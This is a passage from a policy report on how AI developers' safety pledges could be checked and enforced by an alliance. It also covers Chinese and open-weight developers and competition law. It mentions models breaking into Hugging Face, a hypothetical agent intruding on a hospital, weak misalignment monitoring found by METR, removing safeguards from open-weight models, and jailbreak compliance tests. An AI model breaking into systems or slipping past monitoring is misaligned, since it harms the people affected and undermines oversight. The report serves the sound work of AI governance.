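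This promise was easier to check because it called for a document by a set date. It was still hard to judge what the documents contained, since every company chose its own thresholds. Disputes also arose over what the signatories had agreed to. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information several weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its word, while Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. An alliance could have avoided that argument by defining "release" in advance.

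### The three pledges of 2026

AI developers signed three new pledges within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all of them.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November | 4 December |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
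| Main promises | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor, oversight by a board committee | Disclosure of known risks, outside evaluation, the ability to shut models down, sharing of incident reports | Human control, and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" |
| Means of checking | The auditor and the board committee | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |
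| Penalty for a breach | None announced | None specified | None |

The White House Accord is the easiest to check, because it now has deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the six companies agreed with the administration in December. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

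LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The signatories accept that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but sees unanswered questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, believes that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the danger. The chemical industry's record partly supports his view, at least on self-regulation without penalties.

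The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is broader. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But qualifications weaken the promises. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer could refuse an evaluation by saying it didn't meet that condition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

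The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which drafted them, did not intend them as a system of regulation. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could at least quote them back at the companies later. They could, but it is much harder to show that a company has failed to respect human dignity than to show that it has no auditor.

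### Four ways to check a promise

Self-reports are the cheapest check and the easiest to falsify. They work for facts that will come out anyway, such as whether a company has appointed someone, but work badly for problems that managers have ignored. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Partners that relied on a yearly form signed by executives would probably not have learned of those concerns. An alliance could ask the head of each member's safety team to sign a separate statement, and give employees a way to correct it.

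Published evidence is better because outsiders can compare it with what they see. Wang's team scored 16 companies without needing anyone's permission. But each company chooses what to publish, so an alliance should specify which documents its members must publish and when.

In a member review, people who do the same work at another company examine a member's practices. They spot things that a general auditor would miss, but rivals can't easily let each other watch a model in training. The alliance could recruit reviewers from members that don't compete directly, or hire engineers who have left the leading labs. Reviewers who expect to be reviewed in return may also go easy on each other, so every team should include someone from outside the industry.

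An outside audit can be the most thorough check, provided that the auditor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories normally did. An alliance could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors itself.

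Not every member would need an audit every year. If an audit finds 80 per cent of breaches and each member has a two-thirds chance of being audited, audits will find 53 per cent of all breaches. In the earlier example, that is just enough to make members better off keeping the rules. An alliance of nine would need six audits a year, as long as members couldn't predict who would be audited next.

### What METR learned from withheld evidence

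METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, shows how much an outside check depends on access. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

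METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone who had read only the public report would believe. One review can't show how common such gaps are. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see unflattering material, since a developer with something worse to hide might have refused.

An alliance could require each member to show at least one outside reviewer everything it withholds. The reviewer would keep the details secret but publish whether they made the member look better or worse. The reviewer should also state when its conclusion will expire. METR agreed with Anthropic mostly because of what the models couldn't do, so its conclusion may not hold for the next model.

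### When a developer rewrites its own promise

The usefulness of a check depends on the promise being checked, which a developer can often change. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while its rivals carried on, the world would be no safer, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It said the developer that stopped would also lose the means to do safety research at the frontier. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic offered more disclosure, including regular risk reports like the one METR reviewed.

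Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't all object to the February decision for the same reason.

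Anthropic's explanation is what one would expect from an honest developer in a trust dilemma, which will pause if the others do but not alone. A developer that never meant to pause would give the same explanation. The revision therefore lowers trust without settling the matter. Say a rival's trust in a developer is 0.7, and it thinks an honest developer would revise its promise in these circumstances with probability 0.5 and a dishonest one with probability 0.9. After the revision, its trust is

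(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.56.

That is below the 0.6 threshold used throughout, so even an honest revision could end cooperation between two developers. That has not happened here, since Google and OpenAI went on to plan the Standards Authority for Frontier AI with Anthropic.

An alliance can't forbid members to change their minds, because some early promises will turn out to be mistakes. But it could require three months' notice and a published reason, and keep the old rule in force for any model already in training. A member that withdraws a promise because others haven't made it should also state the conditions for renewing it. For example, it could promise to pause if four named companies do, which those companies could test by pausing.

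### A scale of responses to a breach

If expulsion is the only penalty, members will hardly ever use it, and small breaches will go unpunished. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined how villages manage shared forests, fisheries and irrigation. She found that the arrangements that last usually start with mild penalties and increase them for repeated or serious offences. An alliance of developers could do the same.

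| Response | When to use it | What the alliance does |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | A report is late or a result looks odd | Neutral staff ask for an explanation within two weeks |
| Repair plan | The explanation confirms a lapse | The member agrees a deadline, and staff check the repair |
| Extra checks | The member misses the deadline or lapses again | All members learn of it, and the member pays for unannounced audits |
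| Suspension | A breach put others in danger | The member loses its vote and certificate but keeps its duties |
| Public finding | The member hid a serious breach | The alliance publishes what happened |
| Expulsion | The member keeps hiding breaches or misuses what others share | Membership ends, but urgent safety warnings continue |

A member that reports its own breach should start lower on the penalty scale than one that waits for an auditor to find it. Otherwise every member has a reason to keep quiet. For the same reason, staff who decide on penalties should have no access to protected incident reports from the help channel.

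Neutral staff should handle the early steps without a vote, because members have reasons to be too hard on a rival or too soft on a friend. King and Lenox likewise concluded that penalties may need to come from "informed outsiders". Their example is the American film industry, whose trade association leaves ratings to an independent board.

### Why the first finding should not end a membership

Checks produce false alarms. A test may wrongly flag a harmless answer, or two companies may understand a rule differently. If five careful members each have two reviews a year, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a breach, the chance of at least one false finding in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An alliance that expelled members on the first finding would soon lose honest ones.

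If a second, independent review has to confirm each finding, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent, but cheats go uncaught for longer. When a single review catches a cheat 60 per cent of the time, 16 per cent of cheats remain uncaught after a year with two reviews. With confirmation, it takes two years to reach about the same figure. The second reviewer must also use a different method, or it may repeat the first one's mistake.

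Forgiveness also helps after a real lapse. Two developers that each copy the other's last move can keep retaliating long after one mistake. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Where the rewards made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing a later one. The same patience would be foolish after a breach that does lasting damage, such as selling a partner's secrets, so an alliance should decide in advance which breaches are too serious for a second chance.

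### When expulsion makes things worse

An expelled developer keeps building models but no longer has to admit auditors or report incidents, and it may feel free to drop the precautions it took as a member. If it is one of the most capable developers, expelling it may make the greatest danger harder for the alliance to see.

Keeping a careless member is also risky, because the others may relax when they see that nothing happens to it. For example, a careless member might have a 3 per cent yearly chance of causing a serious accident while the alliance restrains it, and 5 per cent once expelled. If the other four members stay careful and have no chance of causing one, expulsion raises the total risk from 3 to 5 per cent. But if keeping the offender led each of the other four to slip to a 1 per cent chance, the total would be about 6.8 per cent. Expulsion is safer whenever keeping the offender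 would raise each of the others' chances above about half a per cent.

When an alliance suspends a member for breaking its word, the others see that a breach has consequences, and the offender still admits auditors and reports incidents. But the offender can also leave, and it will stay only if it expects to regain full membership. The alliance should therefore tell it at the start what it has to fix, who will check the fix and when the suspension will end.

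## Bringing in Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models

Entry tests and audits let a developer earn its place in an alliance by behaving well, but good behaviour may not be enough for Chinese developers or developers of open-weight models. American members could still find a Chinese developer unacceptable because of its government, even if it passed every test. A developer of open-weight models may be unable to follow rules meant for companies that control who uses their models.

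Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models overlap, so it is easy to confuse the objections to each group. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese companies with open-weight models, but Nvidia and the French company Mistral have them too. A rule against open-weight models would therefore shut out Nvidia and Mistral but admit a Chinese company that kept its best model private. An organiser can tell which group an objection applies to by asking whether it would still hold if the developer were French, and whether it would if the model were closed.

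### Why Chinese developers are hard to admit

American law can prevent American and Chinese developers from cooperating even when both want to. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled technology without a licence. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, saying the company was helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu had signed the international safety commitments in Seoul eight months earlier. Published information is generally exempt from these controls, so an alliance runs less legal risk by publishing a test than by sending it privately to a Chinese member.

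The controls can disrupt even routine technical work. When the department listed the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, American engineers didn't know whether they could still discuss technical standards at meetings that Huawei attended. Some held back, which risked leaving Huawei with more influence over the standards. The department changed its rules in June 2020 to let them take part. An AI alliance could ask for a similar ruling before it invites a Chinese member.

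Members may also doubt that a Chinese company can keep a secret from its own government. A Chinese law of 2017 requires organisations to assist with state intelligence work, so a company might promise confidentiality sincerely and then have to break its word. If members trust the company itself at 0.9 but see a 30 per cent chance that the state will override it, their trust in the promise is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, just above the threshold of 0.6. At a 40 per cent chance, their trust falls to 0.54, and the company can do very little to raise it by behaving well.

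Chinese developers have doubts too. American law can also force companies to hand over data in secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) repeats the company's support for the export controls that limit Chinese labs' supply of chips. A Chinese lab that joined an alliance with Anthropic would be cooperating with a company that wants it to have less computing power.

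### Contact since 2018

In October 2018 the Chinese search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, which large American technology companies had founded two years earlier to work out good practice. The Partnership expected Baidu to take part in its working groups, including one on safety-critical systems, and to be the first of several Chinese members.

Baidu, the only Chinese company to have joined the Partnership on AI, left in 2020, according to Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). Baidu reportedly gave cost as the reason. Wired estimated from the Partnership's budget that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion. If that fee was too much, membership can't have been worth much to Baidu. Politics probably mattered too. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Wired that China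 and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. Low-stakes cooperation is easy to start, but a member that gets little from it has little reason to stay when relations worsen.

Brian Tse, then at the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, made more specific proposals at the Foresight Institute's 2019 meeting, which Duettmann and colleagues summarised. He wanted Chinese and foreign developers to work together on preventing accidents, misuse and racing, and on spreading AI's benefits widely. They could do this through partnerships between individual labs, consortia of companies and universities, and communities of experts. Tse thought developers could keep talking even when their governments were quarrelling, because researchers everywhere share many practices. He also recognised that well-meant technical exchanges might have unforeseen uses that harm another country's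 security, and that few people in China worked on the problem full time.

Expert communities have done best at including Chinese participants. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers still have no foreign author. The best-known consortium lost its only Chinese member. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but no leading American lab seems to have announced a similar partnership with a Chinese lab.

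Chinese companies have also made public promises. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax all signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published the promised safety framework by the end of 2025. Five signatories from other countries had not published one either.

A second set of promises came from inside China in December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that China's AI Industry Alliance had organised with a think tank under the industry ministry. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about how their models work. These promises resemble those that American companies had made to the White House, which suggests that the two sides could agree on a basic standard fairly easily. It is harder to say whether the signatories have kept their promises. Researchers could find out by scoring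 the companies' published evidence, as Wang's team did for the White House commitments.

### The dispute over copied answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek. The labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In a memo to a congressional committee that month, quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work.

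Distillation is a normal technique that labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard practice. Critics add that the leading labs trained on other people's writing without asking. But using false accounts to get around a ban is harder to excuse. Anthropic is the main source for its own accusations, though other companies saw some of the same activity. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations use American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The practice therefore looks common, even if outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's counts.

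The dispute gave the American labs a reason to work more closely with one another, and Anthropic began sharing technical signs of distillation with other labs. It also made access harder. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese lab can't openly test it as OpenAI did. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October 2026 and stopped users from altering a conversation's history. Some safety tests work by altering that history, so independent testers may now need special permission to run them.

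The defences seem to work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the defences helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A longer lead gives the American labs more time for safety work, if they use it that way, but it also gives Chinese labs less reason to believe that an invitation to cooperate is sincere.

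An alliance could avoid part of the problem by letting a neutral host test each lab's models and return only the scores, which a lab can't use to train a model.

### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask four things about any joint safety research. It might make AI in general more capable, help a rival to catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm. They compare four areas:

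| Area | Why it can be safe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm a stated claim and rarely uncover new abilities | Inspectors may see hardware or security systems, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw |
| Risk-management standards | They write down what every party already knows | A country may push for rules that favour its own companies |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers need few secrets | Tests for cyberattacks or weapons need many, and testing tricks can improve a rival's model |
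| Shared infrastructure | Software for running tests gives little away | A partner could use shared computing power to build something harmful |

They judge the first two areas easier for rivals than the other two. More than 100 researchers from China, the United States and other countries drew up a research agenda, the Singapore Consensus, in 2025. It likewise treats verification, risk-management standards and some evaluations as matters of common interest.

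Verification differs from evaluation because it starts with a claim. An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, whereas a verifier checks one statement, for example that a developer used no more than a certain amount of computing power. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way. Its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with cameras of an agreed resolution, and the country being flown over could inspect the aircraft first.

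For AI, a lab might divide the record of a training run into 100 segments and publish a digital fingerprint of the whole record, so that others could detect any later changes. Inspectors would pick segments at random and repeat the calculations on the lab's own machines. If the lab had falsified five segments, checking 20 would give inspectors a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, and checking 40 would raise that to 93 per cent. Methods like this are still immature, and they can't reveal a second run in an undeclared data centre.

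Rivals also have a reason to develop such tools together. Chinese and American labs would each distrust an inspection tool that only the other side had built. In a joint project, either partner could still try to hide a flaw that let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people who find faults in it.

Risk-management standards are safer still, because nobody has to open a data centre to outsiders or hand over a model. Developers could agree on what counts as an incident, what a report should contain, or what a company should do when a model passes a danger threshold. The main risk is political, since governments and companies have long used international standards to help their own industries, though Bucknall and colleagues consider serious misuse by Chinese participants uncommon.

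Evaluations need more care because a good tester tries to get the most out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A rival that learns the next such trick during a joint test can improve its own model without doing the research. Rivals could instead start by testing whether models make up facts, or how well safeguards work in different languages. Chinese developers could contribute a lot to the language tests because they know how people try to mislead models in Chinese.

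In the early 1960s the United States gave its rival, the Soviet Union, the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union could use the lock to prevent an accident that would have endangered both countries, and the design was simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. The warning about penalties that reach a model's written reasoning is a similar case.

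### The US and China incident channel

In diplomacy, a confidence-building measure is a step that makes a misunderstanding less likely without limiting anyone's weapons or technology. After the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line, and its operators sent each other test messages every hour. A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, listed six such measures for AI: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared tests and data.

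A warning system can work at very low trust. Suppose mutual warnings are worth 2 to each side, and sending warnings to a rival that never returns them costs only 0.2. Taking part pays when

2*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* > 0.09.

The two governments have taken steps towards such a system. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed this the next day. The American statement refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference may be harmless, but neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim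 and Kok, 2026) describes the plan as moving ahead despite the accusations of AI theft, so the quarrel over distillation did not stop the governments from talking.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. After the meeting, he announced an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent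 says* (2026) reports that the leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. News reports of the meeting gave no sign that the channel was in use.

A direct line between governments helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Such a line is also a slow way to warn a company. If a Chinese lab's agent broke into an American hospital, the lab would have to notice and tell officials in Beijing, who would have to decide whether to tell Washington. Officials there would then have to find the hospital.

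An alliance could shorten the route by keeping a shared list of contacts who can be reached day and night at every large developer, including Chinese developers outside the alliance. These contacts would exchange only the facts needed to stop an incident, such as which system an agent has entered and how to cut it off. The organiser should get both governments' consent first and arrange a test call every month. If a developer misses two calls in a row, the others will know not to rely on it in an emergency.

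### What developers of open-weight models can promise

Many safety rules are hard for developers of open-weight models to follow, even European ones, which raise none of these questions about states and secrets. The rules are written for companies that can monitor their users, block some of them and correct or withdraw a model. A developer can't do this with copies that people have downloaded and run themselves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, as researchers did in 2023 to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

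The developer can still meet some duties in full, and others have a reasonable substitute.

| Duty | Can it comply? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Yes | Tests of versions without safeguards as well |
| Documentation | Yes | The usual documents, plus advice for companies that adapt the model |
| Incident reports | In part | A public address for reports, and agreements with companies that host the model |
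| Monitoring and blocking users | Only on its own service | Hosts do this for the copies they run |
| Fixing a flaw | In part | A corrected version and a warning to known users |
| Withdrawing a model | No | A trial period before the parameters are published |
| Protecting parameters from theft | Until release | Full protection until the tests are complete |

Tests matter more for developers of open-weight models, because they can't undo a release. The tests also need to be different, because testers learn little from a model's refusals when users can train it to stop refusing. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as harmful as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. An alliance could require a similar test from every developer of a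 capable open-weight model, though a small firm would need help to pay for it.

Some safeguards are harder to remove than refusals. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered texts related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after they trained it on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, and the filtering barely affected its performance on other tasks. But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Developers also have to filter the data from the start of training, which is a reason to bring these developers into the alliance well before their next release.

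A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its parameters, but a trial period partly makes up for this. The developer first offers the model through its own service, where it can still fix or remove the model, and publishes the parameters later. If outsiders find 30 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each month, they will have found about 66 per cent of the original total after three months. A three-month delay is a real sacrifice for a developer whose appeal lies in being quick and open, so an alliance could ask for it only when a model is much more capable than the open-weight models already available.

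Incident reports will always be incomplete, because nobody sees what happens on a private computer. But many customers run open-weight models through cloud companies, which can notice misuse and report it. Those companies would have to join the scheme too.

Open-weight developers are easier to check than their rivals in one respect, because anyone can test a published model without asking permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and reported that one complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The centre is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but other researchers can download the same DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

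### The case for exclusion and the case for inclusion

The security case against admitting Chinese developers is strongest when it comes to sharing secrets. A collection of jailbreaks that helps a defender repair a model could also help a spy attack one. Details of how a lab protects its parameters are just as sensitive, and an alliance can't take back what it has shared. Bessent argues that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models is to keep its lead. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could end up in military or surveillance systems. If they are right, anything that helps a Chinese lab catch up may also make the world less safe, even if the lab's staff mean well.

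The safety case for admitting Chinese and open-weight developers is that their accidents can hurt everyone. Chinese developers are months behind the leaders and will go on building advanced models whether or not they are invited to join. A lab that receives no warnings will repeat other developers' mistakes. Members that have no contact with it will also know less about how careful it is, so they may assume it is careless and rush their own work.

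Both cases can be right about different things. In the earlier example with five developers, two careless outsiders left a yearly accident risk of about 10 per cent. If shared warnings cut each outsider's chance of an accident from 5 to 4 per cent, the total falls to about 8 per cent. If the shared information also makes the outsiders' models more powerful and raises each outsider's chance to 6 per cent, the total rises to nearly 12 per cent. An alliance can therefore send Chinese developers urgent warnings and work with them on standards, while keeping threat details and weapons tests from them.

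Evidence could shift that boundary. Excluding Chinese developers would look wiser if attackers used information from a confidential warning, or if a Chinese developer used a joint test to improve a dangerous ability or kept using false accounts after promising to stop. If Chinese developers fixed the flaws they were told about, kept small secrets for several years and reported embarrassing incidents of their own, the case for including them would be stronger. An organiser could start by warning ten developers, including some Chinese ones, about the same flaw and testing their next models for it. If the Chinese developers fixed it as often as the others, members would know that it is worth sending them warnings, but not whether they can keep a secret.

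The case for excluding open-weight developers depends on how dangerous their models are. A single release that helped many people make a biological weapon could not be undone, and membership might make it seem respectable. The case for including them is that they will publish anyway, more and more businesses depend on their models, and defenders sometimes need a model they can run on their own machines, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

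An alliance should judge a release by how much it adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open-weight ones. To measure this, researchers could give groups of volunteers different tools and compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. If the group using the new model without safeguards did hardly better than the others, the alliance would have little reason to object to the release. If that group did much better, the developer should keep the parameters private, and the alliance could reasonably make that a condition of membership for companies from any country.

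## Staying within competition law and answering the charge of exclusion

An alliance that requires members to keep a dangerous model private is asking competitors to agree on what they will sell. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to prevent such agreements, because customers usually lose when rivals hold back products together. The organiser has to keep the alliance within that law. Smaller developers will also want an answer if they suspect the founders of using safety standards to shut them out.

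### How the law treats agreements between rivals

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, including those that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and a private party that wins can collect three times its losses.

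A safety motive is a weak defence under competition law. An association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who undercut one another would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. The labs' case for slowing down together is similar. A safety standard is easier to defend if it also helps the market work, for instance by letting customers compare products.

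Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 forms of AI cooperation and concluded that companies could structure them to avoid serious legal trouble. But they warn that the law applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and that fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Private claims can be larger still. One against Mastercard in Britain sought £14 billion for 46 million consumers but settled for £200 million.

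Hua and Belfield also point out that AI companies compete on how responsible they are. A safety agreement can therefore break the law if it limits how much members do for safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An alliance should set only minimum standards and leave each member free to exceed them and to advertise that it does.

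### Which agreements carry the most risk

A joint pause carries the most risk under competition law because it limits output. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, and other developers stop work on similar models until the first developer has dealt with the danger.

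| Version | What developers do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | High, since a court may condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, which tells them all when to pause | Fairly high, though objective tests would help the defence |
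| Legal duty | They obey a law that requires the pause | None |

A voluntary pause can easily look like an agreement. If a lab promises to pause if named rivals do too, a court might treat the promise as an offer that the rivals accept by pausing. A lab should get legal advice before making such a promise.

In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, private plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit claims that this could harm paying subscribers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but executives who praise an idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to carry it out, so the plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies made such an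 agreement.

Courts condemn price fixing just as readily, but an alliance can easily avoid it because it has no need to discuss prices. If two labs agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both could afford the testing, their intentions would be no defence.

Market division is more likely to happen by accident. Two labs could probably agree that one will study biological risks while the other studies hacking, because dividing research carries little legal risk. The risk becomes severe once an alliance's agreements involve customers. The labs would break the law if they also agreed that one would sell to businesses and the other to consumers.

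Exchanging sensitive information is a moderate risk, but the hardest to avoid, because an alliance exists partly to exchange information. Test results for an unreleased model may reveal what it can do and when it will come out. Rivals that know one another's launch dates can compete less hard without agreeing to. A list of jailbreaks is much safer to share, since it contains little about anyone's commercial plans.

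Felstead thinks most safety cooperation short of a pause would survive in court. That fits experience so far, as OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings, apparently without any action from competition authorities. The labs also have an interest in exaggerating the legal obstacle when they ask for special treatment.

Still, legal uncertainty alone can stop an agreement. In the trust example, if there is a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost each developer 10, the value of mutual care falls from 2 to 1 and the trust threshold rises to 0.75.

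### American guidance since 2024

From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave companies alone. One covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market, and another covered joint research that had at least three independent rivals. The leading labs would often have been too large to qualify. They could have made more use of the agencies' promise to weigh up a restriction that a useful joint project needed, even if the agencies would otherwise condemn that kind of restriction automatically.

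The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions, according to Mondaq. The law hadn't changed, but companies no longer had written guidance on how the agencies would apply it. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", as Berger reports.

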